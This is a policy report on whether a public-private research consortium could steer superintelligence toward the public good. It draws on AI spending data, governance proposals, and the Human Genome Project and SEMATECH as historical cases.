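# Can a public-private research consortium steer superintelligence toward the public good?

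## What a joint public-private programme would have to change

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. No system yet meets that description. Some US official documents since September 2026 use the term much more loosely, to mean AI in general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a lower threshold. It is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, though authors define the threshold differently. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Training and running them takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which engineers often measure in hours of use.

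In a public-private research consortium, governments, universities and companies pool money, staff or equipment for shared research under agreed rules. Such consortia have worked on the human genome and computer chips. Some people now want one for the most advanced AI, so that it benefits the public at large and profit and military rivalry do not decide what gets built.

### Who is building it, and who pays

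Nearly all the organisations trying to build superintelligence are companies. City AM's *Big Tech results* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, describing his aim as "personal superintelligence for billions of people". OpenAI and Anthropic are the two leading start-ups. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both and resigned in September 2026, wrote that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

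Most of the money goes into data centres. After first-quarter earnings in April 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $725 billion on capital projects during the year, by the count in Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. They had spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. The plans have shifted since, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks them company by company, in billions of dollars:

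| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in July 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's small cut came from late deliveries by outside suppliers, so it is weak evidence of how much the company wants to spend. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives up to $828 billion for five companies. That equals the top of the range for the other four plus $88.1 billion for Elon Musk's SpaceX, a figure from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*,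 which summarises Financial Times reporting. Bank of America's 2027 estimate for the big data-centre operators goes as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Much of the equipment in these budgets serves paying customers, and the companies' headline plans do not separate it from the equipment used to train new models. A public programme would therefore not have to match $720 billion to reach the frontier, though these figures do not show how much less would be enough.

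Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. Their spending had not previously exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Amazon alone took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

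### What profit and rivalry do to research

Spending on this scale has to earn a return, and investors are watching for one. In April, Alphabet and Meta each added about $10 billion to their spending plans on the same day. Alphabet's shares rose 6.6% in late trading, while Meta's fell more than 6%. Business Standard explained that Google had a growing cloud business to show for its spending, whereas Meta sells no cloud services. By October investors had lost patience with Alphabet too. Its shares dropped 13% after results in which, according to Finance.ua, managers conceded that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much advertising income as ordinary search links. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce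 a spending cut within six months.

A manager under that pressure will tend to favour work that somebody will pay for soon, such as coding tools or advertising, over a drug for a disease of poor countries or a safety method that every competitor can copy once it is published. Speed also matters, because users go to the first good product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute. Coxon was more careful than his headline phrase suggests. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but that he worried about the pressure on teams to skip steps in oversight. These insiders' accounts of the pressure are weaker evidence than a documented case of a laboratory dropping a safety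 check to release a product.

Governments face a different pressure, the fear that a rival state will develop superintelligence first. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Even Amodei, in his essay calling for a slower pace, held that laboratories in democracies should slow only as far as America's lead over China allows. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and partly for that reason China's foreign ministry responded with a warning about "vicious competition".

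The one thing Washington and Beijing managed to agree on in November 2024 was that neither should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That agreement shows the military stakes. A state that fears a rival's lead has reasons to keep results secret, to assign able researchers to cyber attack and defence, and to see a delay for safety as helping the other side. This is an inference from incentives, and it does not show how much research has actually shifted in these ways.

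### The case for building it together

The argument for a joint programme has four steps, and they do not all support the same kind of body.

Markets underfund research whose benefits the funder cannot sell. Economists use "public good" in a narrower sense for the extreme case, something that one person's use does not use up and that nobody can easily keep others from using. A published safety method comes close. Suppose a safety result costs 10 to produce and is worth 4 to each of five laboratories. Its total value is 20, but a laboratory that paid for it alone would lose 6, so none does. If all five shared the cost equally, each would pay 2 for a result worth 4 to it.

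Three laboratories could cover the cost of 10 by paying about 3.3 each, and each would still gain a little under 0.7. But the two outside the deal would collect the full 4 for nothing, so every laboratory would rather be one of those two, and the deal can stall while they all wait. Binding dues would end the stall, and so would a government that paid the 10 out of taxes. Medicines for poor patients go unfunded for another reason. A company could charge for them and turn away those who don't pay, but the patients have little money, so sales revenue falls short of what the medicine is worth. Public money helps in both cases, but neither requires a shared laboratory, and a grant fund might be enough. The illustration also doesn't cover safety work that makes a product more reliable, which a company may well pay for on its own.

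Rivals have reason to cut corners. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describes a race between American laboratories inside a larger race between the United States and China. The race with China supplies the excuse for the race between laboratories, because "if we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding rules at home.

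Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay in place, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. A hunter who trusts the others does best by staying, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. The stag here is a frontier that moves slowly enough to make safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. If that is right, the players can slow the race without a world government, but they need assurance, meaning a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators whom the laboratories engage, and who judge by thresholds the laboratories set, would not convince a rival government.

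The stag hunt comparison depends largely on the hare, the reward for racing ahead alone, being small. If the first company or state to reach superintelligence gains lasting dominance, the lead is worth more than the shared slowdown and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, in which cooperation requires penalties as well as monitoring. Trump's remark implies a prize of that kind. Landemore and Tang assume that racing on "might ruin everyone", including the leader, and a reader who thinks that risk is low will not find their version of the game convincing. A joint programme would end the race among its members by giving them one result to share. It would not stop outsiders from racing, and if the leading companies stayed out, the programme would be another competitor.

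Cost is another obstacle. No university has a research budget close to Amazon's $220 billion, and most countries don't either. According to the Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. The newspaper suggests that middle powers pool what they have. Pooling helps if the partners together have enough chips and staff to build a frontier model. It is unclear whether the European Union's 5% plus some smaller shares is enough, and this matters a great deal for any project that doesn't include the United States.

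The last step is that whoever owns a system that outperforms people at nearly everything will have influence over work, science and war that no firm has had before. AI companies already have some of that reach. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before her essay with Tang, Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, that Google reported more than 900 million for Gemini and that Meta reported a billion for its assistant. This concentration of power is probably the strongest reason to want public control. It can also most easily become an argument against a consortium, since merging the leading laboratories would leave power in fewer hands unless the consortium's rules divided control.

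### Who gets to define the public good

Elected governments have the most obvious claim, because they can tax and legislate and voters can remove them. Their policies can still differ greatly from what voters want. Hendrix collected five differently worded national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown. A national government also answers only to its own citizens.

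The United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers and a mandate from all 193 member states, released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes making the panel the shared evidence base for policy, and cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as proof that nations can choose common scientific infrastructure over competition. Governments can use such evidence to judge how dangerous a model is, but not to settle how much danger is worth accepting for a faster cure.

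That leaves ordinary citizens. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide in 1976 whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city gave the question to a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards close to those that scientists had recommended. But the board was advising a city that had a say over the building, and no public authority has a similar say over frontier AI worldwide.

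Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Landemore's earlier essay describes three stages for getting there. First, AI systems would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and would draft a statement within months, broken down by region where views differ. Next, people would debate online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country would feed into a global assembly that could ratify the text or replace it.

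She acknowledges that the people who answer may not represent the world, that the AI models summarising their answers have values of their own, and that the laboratories would control the tools. The Economist compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found the models often more extreme than the average respondent. The laboratories' record with consultations is mixed. Anthropic tested a model in 2023 on principles from about 1,000 Americans, but in January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with a few outside experts and input from the model itself.

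The final text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and expects those who reject it to lose reputation and be excluded from joint safety research or preferential chip supply. Exclusion is a penalty only if a joint body has something worth withholding, so this is one place where a consortium could fit into her scheme.

Other writers doubt that an assembly can do so much. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that an assembly is suited to choosing values and acceptable risks, but gives it no such role in diagnosing an urgent technical incident. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that scholars have concentrated on randomly chosen, temporary panels and neglected the lasting publics on which democracy depends. A laboratory that runs for decades would outlive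 any single panel. A permanent assembly is at least possible, since Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* records that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others.

In a sensible division of work, citizens would choose the purposes, scientists would report what the systems do, and governments would provide money and enforcement. This division fails when the three disagree, and the written rules on who has the final say then determine the outcome.

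### Four tests and nine cases

Four questions follow for any body that claims to steer advanced AI toward the public good:

- Capability: can it reach the frontier, with enough compute, money and skilled people?
- Decision rights: who decides what it builds and releases, and who can overrule them?
- Terms of use: who may use the results, and for what? This includes benefit sharing, the rules that give members or outsiders a share of results, access or profits.
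- Durability: do the rules survive money, rivals and the host state, meaning the country whose law and police power reach the laboratories, staff and chips?

A body can pass one of these tests without passing the others. An open, well-governed laboratory that trails the companies by three years would have little influence over superintelligence. A frontier laboratory that its host state can seize has formal decision rights that the state can override.

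This report applies these questions to nine cases. The Human Genome Project faced a commercial rival, and SEMATECH put competing chip companies in one body with the US Defense Department, so together they faced the commercial and military pressures that worry people about AI. OpenAI started with a charter for public benefit and then had to deal with investors and military customers. Four cases are proposals: a CERN for AI; a Multinational AGI Consortium that would run one laboratory and ban the rest; a project led by the United States and its allies, modelled on the satellite body Intelsat; and open global investment, which would spread ownership of AI companies instead. Two are recent programmes, the Genesis Mission Consortium in the United States and the European Future AI Initiative.

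This sample leaves out consortia that collapsed before anyone had heard of them, which probably makes joint research look easier than it is. The two older consortia have long records, but neither was trying to build anything like superintelligence. The designs address the right problem but have no track record.

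## The Human Genome Project: a public consortium against a commercial rival

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, called bases, in human DNA. From 1998, a company tried to finish the same job first and sell the result.

### Who built it and who paid

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, started the Human Genome Project with the US Department of Energy. Laboratories in Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China also took part. According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing.

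The project cost about $3 billion by the usual estimate. That also paid for genetic maps, better sequencing technology and the genomes of five other organisms, including yeast and the mouse. Some biologists thought the project was a poor use of money. One of them, Martin Rechsteiner, told the New York Times that it was "bad science" and "hyped science", according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology.

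James Watson, then head of the NIH's genome centre, promised at a press conference to spend part of the budget on ethics. He was answering a reporter's question and had not cleared the idea with anyone. The two American agencies later spent 3% to 5% of their yearly project budgets on ethical, legal and social questions. On a total of $3 billion, that share is $90 million to $150 million. This was the largest bioethics programme in the world at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues*. The money paid for research into the consequences of genetic information, but it gave the ethicists no veto over what the laboratories sequenced or published.

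### The Bermuda Principles

Before the project, a successful biologist "held onto their own data as long as they could", as the genome scientist David Haussler puts it in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. The American funders had already shortened the wait. Their 1991 policy, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, called for release within six months. In February 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed on something much faster, which worked like this:

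1. A sequencing centre told the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international body of genome scientists, which region of the genome it meant to sequence. HUGO would post these plans on its website, as an archive kept by the U.S. Department of Energy records, so that two centres did not do the same work by accident.
2. The centre's machines read short fragments of DNA, and software joined the overlapping ones into longer pieces. Once a piece reached 1,000 to 2,000 bases, the centre was to release it within 24 hours, mistakes included. Guyer, in *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, records this threshold for unfinished data.
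3. The centre sent finished sequence to the public databases. A second Bermuda meeting in 1997 set a quality standard for it, which HUGO summarised as no more than one error in 10,000 bases for most of the sequence.
4. Everything went into the public domain, where anyone could use it for any purpose without paying.

Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the 24-hour rule to John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had worked on the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Researchers studying that species shared unfinished data to catch errors and track progress. The human project also used the rule to discourage gene patents, which many scientists feared would hold up research.

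Patents are granted only for something new, so once a sequence is on a public website, nobody who applies later can claim to have discovered it. Under the six-month rule, a laboratory could have filed for a patent on its own data before releasing it, and so could a company that sequenced the same stretch in the meantime. The 24-hour rule left almost no time for either. Companies could still patent things they built with the sequence, such as drugs, and Maxson Jones and colleagues note that free data encouraged some patents while undercutting others.

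Germany, Japan and France had rules, or were preparing them, that conflicted with daily release, partly because they wanted publicly funded scientists to commercialise their results. Administrators at the largest funders wrote letters threatening to expel countries that did not make exceptions for the project. But they treated the daily deadline itself as an aspiration, so that smaller centres could stay in the project.

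### Celera enters

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project was aiming for 2005. The economist Heidi Williams writes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010) that Celera sold access to its data for substantial fees and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery they made with it.

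The public side brought its finishing date forward to 2003. It also promised a rough draft before then, so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as early as possible. The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for British sequencing within days of Venter's announcement. Many observers credited Celera with the faster pace, and according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, the company's entry "galvanised the public effort".

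Some scientists criticized the competition. The public project had been aiming for a nearly perfect sequence, but under competition it released a draft first. The Scientist's *Public Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* quotes a commentary by the genome scientist Phil Green, who thought that competition encouraged "shortcuts that may compromise the ultimate result". He and others also disputed Celera's claim to have assembled its genome by its own method. That dispute was hard to settle because Celera could download the public project's openly released data.

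On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced the draft sequence and credited both teams, which had sequenced about 90% of the genome. The teams remained separate and spent months negotiating over how to publish and who could see Celera's data. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who advised Celera, said in The Scientist's *Negotiating the Human Genome* that Israeli-Palestinian peace talks were no harder than these. The papers came out in February 2001, the public one in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public laboratories continued and declared the work finished in April 2003.

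### What Celera's ownership did to research

When Celera published its draft, some of its genes were not yet in the public databases. Anyone could look at them on Celera's website or order a free DVD, but a company that wanted to use one in a product had to reach an agreement with Celera. This contractual protection ended for each gene once the public project sequenced it, which everyone knew would happen by 2003 at the latest. For up to two years, Celera controlled the commercial use of some genes while anyone could use the rest, which let Williams measure the effect of that control.

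She had data on 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682, or about 6%. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers published from 2001 to 2009 that linked it to a disease or some other trait, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it. She compared Celera's genes with those the public project had sequenced in 2001, the year she assigns to all of Celera's genes.

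| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of papers | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | About 3% | 5.4% |

These gaps are over 40%, but they could overstate the effect of Celera's protection. If the public laboratories had sequenced the most interesting genes first, Celera would have been left with genes that scientists had less reason to study anyway. Williams made two further comparisons to address this. She followed the same gene over time to see whether research on it increased once Celera's protection ended. She also compared Celera's genes with one another to see whether those it held for longer attracted less research. Within that group, a gene's apparent promise did not predict when the public project sequenced it, so the timing was close to random.

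Across all her methods, Williams estimates that Celera's ownership reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. She published the final version of the paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013. She points to a similar result from a study of genetically engineered mice that DuPont controlled, in which citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% after the restrictions ended.

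The effect lasted for years after the ownership ended. A plausible reason is that scientists tend to study genes that already have published research, so a gene with a slow start stays behind, though the counts in the table cannot prove that. The counts also don't show whether patients lost much. A diagnostic test is fairly quick to develop, and the directory that Williams used listed only laboratories that had chosen to report.

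She is also careful not to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company made the public consortium finish two years sooner, research on every gene may have started earlier, and that could outweigh the harm to 6% of them. Her result concerns the form of Celera's reward. Given that the company had entered, she suggests, it might have been better to pay it a lump sum and put its genes in the public domain at once.

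### The genome project on the four tests

The project did well on capability, reaching the frontier of its field and finishing two years ahead of its original schedule. The work suited a consortium because the centres could divide the genome by region and because more money fairly reliably produced more sequence.

The Human Genome Project compares less well on who held the power to decide. The leading scientists drafted the rules and the two big funders enforced them. Voters had a say only through the legislatures that approved the public money, and the Wellcome Trust did not answer to voters. That may have been good enough for a project whose main output was a reference sequence. But the consortium got its most public-spirited rule because a few administrators favoured it and could threaten to expel others, and a different pair of funders could have used the same power to keep the data private.

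The project's terms of use were simple, since anyone could use all the data. Europe's new AI laboratory has not yet settled its licensing rules. Equal access does not guarantee equal benefit, though. A drug company with a thousand chemists gets more out of free genome data than a clinic in a poor country, and the Bermuda Principles had no provision for sharing the profits.

The rules also survived a commercial rival and several governments that preferred patents, and the project's leaders extended them to the other organisms in 1998. The American government, as host, was never a serious threat to the rules because it wanted the data published. Data sharing has been harder to maintain in later research. Maxson Jones and colleagues find that funding agencies' policies often differ from those of the big international projects, and the Santa Cruz institute's title refers to a "broken promise"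 to share data.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, 2024), Lilian Coral proposes the genome project as a model for AI. Coral heads the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank. She objects to the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which the heads of leading AI companies made in a 2023 statement on extinction risk. In the passage that the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* reprints, she argues that this comparison has encouraged states to stockpile resources for national supremacy. She wants universities, national laboratories and companies around the world to develop AI's benefits together, as governments did with the genome.

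Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) makes a similar argument more combatively, casting OpenAI as the new Celera and calling for public money to build open models. It concedes that openness had strong advocates in the 1990s but none in AI. Several designs for a public project have appeared since 2023, so a shortage of advocates no longer looks like the main problem.

These writers hope that open release can defeat private capture. Celera could charge for a gene only while nobody else offered it, so the public project could end the company's hold on that gene by posting it for free. No government had to regulate Celera or buy it out. This is an attractive way to beat a monopoly, but it needs a free substitute that arrives soon, is about as good as the paid product, and is safe to give away.

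The genome was a fixed target, but frontier AI has no endpoint. Suppose that a public project always publishes its results a year after the companies do. With a genome, that lag stops mattering once the last gene is public, because the companies have nothing left to sell. With frontier AI, the companies would always be a year ahead, and customers who need the best system would keep paying for it. Open release would still help by lowering the price of older systems, but it would not give the public a say over the newest ones. The companies could also add whatever the public project published to their own work, as Celera did.

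Coral could answer that parts of AI do have an end point, since a dataset or a test of whether a model deceives its users can be completed. The genome project also produced methods and habits of sharing that remained in use after the sequencing was finished. This seems right, and it is a good argument for public work on those parts of AI, but a weaker one for a consortium that aims to decide what the most capable systems are for.

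Publishing a trained AI model can also pose a greater safety risk than publishing the human genome did. The worry about genetic data was mostly that an employer or insurer might learn something about a particular person and use it, and posting a reference sequence added little to that danger. But anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, can run it. If the model can help its user break into computer networks or design a pathogen, publishing the weights gives that help to everyone, and nobody can recall the copies.

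The consortium could instead keep the weights private and let people use the model over the internet, refusing some requests. It could do this at cost and still undercut a monopolist, but it would lose much of what made the Bermuda rule work. Copying a DNA sequence costs next to nothing, whereas somebody has to pay for the compute behind every answer from a model. The Bermuda rule could also be the same for everyone because nobody had to judge whether a given stretch of DNA was safe to post. With a dangerous model, the consortium would itself become a gatekeeper, deciding who gets access and which requests to refuse. While it held back a system for safety, a less careful company could sell something similar without competition.

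Even Real World Data Science agrees that ethical questions should come before the release of any open model. Coral would probably say that governments started hoarding because people dwelt on the danger. She has a point about most AI, which is nowhere near that dangerous. But the danger of a system that outperforms people at nearly everything comes from what it can do, and a better metaphor would not remove that danger.

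The private side now also has more money, reversing the position in the genome race. Celera was a single start-up competing with the governments of several rich countries and a wealthy charity, so when it sped up, the public side could too. Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than 70 times the cost of the whole genome project, a gap far too large for inflation since the 1990s to explain. A public AI project would now need a far larger budget to respond to the companies as the genome project responded to Celera.

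Coral has a better reply here. She wants industry inside the partnership and is not proposing to beat the companies, and she counts Celera's programme as a complement to the public one. The history only partly supports her. The public laboratories cooperated well with one another but competed with Celera, and the two sides struggled even to agree on publication terms. Companies will want something in return for joining.

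Biohub's project with the Department of Energy and NIH gives an idea of what a public-private consortium costs. Biohub, a research organisation that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund, is building datasets on human cells to train AI models for biology. The project started in April 2026 and added government and company partners that October. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) puts the total at $1.8 billion, of which more than $500 million is federal money already spent on earlier data. Meta, Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs are contributing $300 million between them. In CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, says commercial funders can work on the data during an embargo period before the public sees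 it. There is no embargo on the government-funded data.

The genome project is a fair model for this kind of AI work, because the task is finite and its result can be published. But the partners have dropped the 24-hour rule for the data that companies pay for, which is embargoed instead. The embargo is defensible, because some of that data might not exist without it. Still, Celera's head start lasted two years at most, and Williams estimates that it held back research for much longer, so the length of Biohub's embargoes matters a good deal.

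## SEMATECH: rival firms and the US Defense Department in one research body

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", brought rival companies into one consortium, unlike the genome project, whose commercial rival stayed outside. Fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve how they made chips, and the US Defense Department paid about half the cost until 1996.

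### Why competitors and the Pentagon joined

American chipmakers lost a large part of their market to Japan in the 1980s. One of Japan's advantages was yield, the share of chips that work. In 1986, 75% of Japanese chips passed electrical testing, compared with 60% of American ones, according to industry figures in a review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). A factory with a low yield pays as much for each silicon wafer as its competitor but gets fewer chips to sell from it.

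The Pentagon was worried about weapons, and in 1987 a task force of its advisory Defense Science Board warned that American forces relied on superior technology to win. According to SEMATECH's final report to the department (1997), the task force called dependence on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips an "unacceptable situation". Its main recommendation was that industry and government form a consortium to develop better ways of making chips.

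The founding members were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity. Only American-owned companies could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away Hitachi's US subsidiary.

### Money, staff and access to results

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales every year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

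Congress matched the dues with up to $100 million a year, and the law capped public money at half of the research budget. Over the whole period, the government contributed $848 million and the members $863 million. Each company had one vote on the board, whatever it paid. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that managed the grant, attended as a non-voting observer.

In 1991, 219 of the 716 people at SEMATECH were on loan from member companies, usually for two years. They made up nearly 60% of the technical staff. Executives told the auditors that technology spread most easily through personal contact, so the loans were also a way to get results back to the members' factories.

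SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and members could still do any research they liked on their own. At first it licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, then to other American companies for a nominal royalty. Equipment makers that developed a machine with its help could not sell it to non-members for one year. The Defense Department could use all of SEMATECH's intellectual property on the same terms as a member.

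Equipment makers needed customers around the world to survive, so in 1991 SEMATECH replaced the one-year ban with a right for members to order first. Suppliers could then sell to Japanese chipmakers as soon as a product was ready. Rockwell, a member, pointed out that American suppliers had to be strong enough to compete worldwide, but that their best machines would then help the Japanese companies the members were trying to catch.

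### The antitrust problem, then and now

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to fix prices or limit output, and a shared laboratory gives them a place to make such agreements. Pooling research can also replace several competing efforts with one. In the United States, a private party that wins an antitrust suit can normally collect three times its losses, so even a small chance of losing in court may deter companies from a joint project.

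The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk without exempting anyone. It required courts to judge joint research by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Companies that notified the government of their venture were also liable only for actual damages. If the venture caused $50 million in losses, its members would owe $50 million plus interest and legal costs, where before they might have owed $150 million. Congress later extended the law to joint production and to bodies that set technical standards.

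AI companies that pooled research today would come under the same law. According to the Department of Justice, the rule of reason applies automatically to any venture the act covers, but the act limits damages only for ventures that file a notification. An AI consortium modeled on SEMATECH would therefore have reasonable legal protection from the start.

An agreement to slow down is legally riskier. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its 2026 analysis, *AI Pacing Agreements*, that a court could see such a pact as competitors restricting output or innovation, and finds that existing law offers only partial protection. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

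Officials were unenthusiastic about exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption just to talk about safety, which his company had been doing with Anthropic and Google for weeks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also suggested that existing law was enough and offered any frontier laboratory a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

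A meeting does not stop a private lawsuit, though, and there is little official guidance. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. The Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months.

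Antitrust uncertainty may already have limited cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's models, but only those already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust worries may keep unreleased systems out of such work. The companies might have had other reasons to keep their newest models from a rival, so the example is weak evidence at best.

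The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would exempt companies that exchange information or make agreements solely to reduce certain AI security risks, such as hidden backdoors in a model. That is much narrower than a joint laboratory, and narrower than the broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown that the companies requested from Congress and regulators, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such coordination needs special protection.

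### From shared methods to equipment suppliers

SEMATECH first planned to buy equipment, experiment with it in its own factory in Austin, Texas, and pass the resulting production methods to its members. But early in 1989 a SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and concluded that those suppliers would not survive without a major effort. In 1991 about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget went into projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

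Members probably also found it easier to agree to focus on suppliers, since improving a machine they all bought gave away less than sharing details of their own factories. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, had been trying to develop 28 subsystems for a single machine at once because its customers each wanted different modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, and the top ten became the standard system, which cut nine months from development.

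Three members left because of the new direction. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had given up developing processes for advanced chips in order to hand out money to equipment companies.

The largest project gave them some support. SEMATECH spent $145 million on lithography, the step that transfers a circuit pattern onto a chip, mainly with two American suppliers. By 1992 both had machines that the auditors thought closed the technical gap with Japan, but one of the suppliers, GCA, still shut down. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* calls SEMATECH's $75 million investment in GCA perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

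Federal funding was meant to be temporary. When DARPA proposed to cut its yearly contribution from $100 million to $80 million, ten of the twelve remaining members were unwilling to pay more to make up the difference. Congress renewed the funding in 1993. In 1994, with the American industry back in the lead, SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal money, and the last $50 million came in fiscal year 1996. SEMATECH later became an international consortium, as gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years* describes.

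### What SEMATECH achieved

American chipmakers overtook Japan's in world market share in 1992, and SEMATECH's final report calls the consortium a "resounding success". But the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

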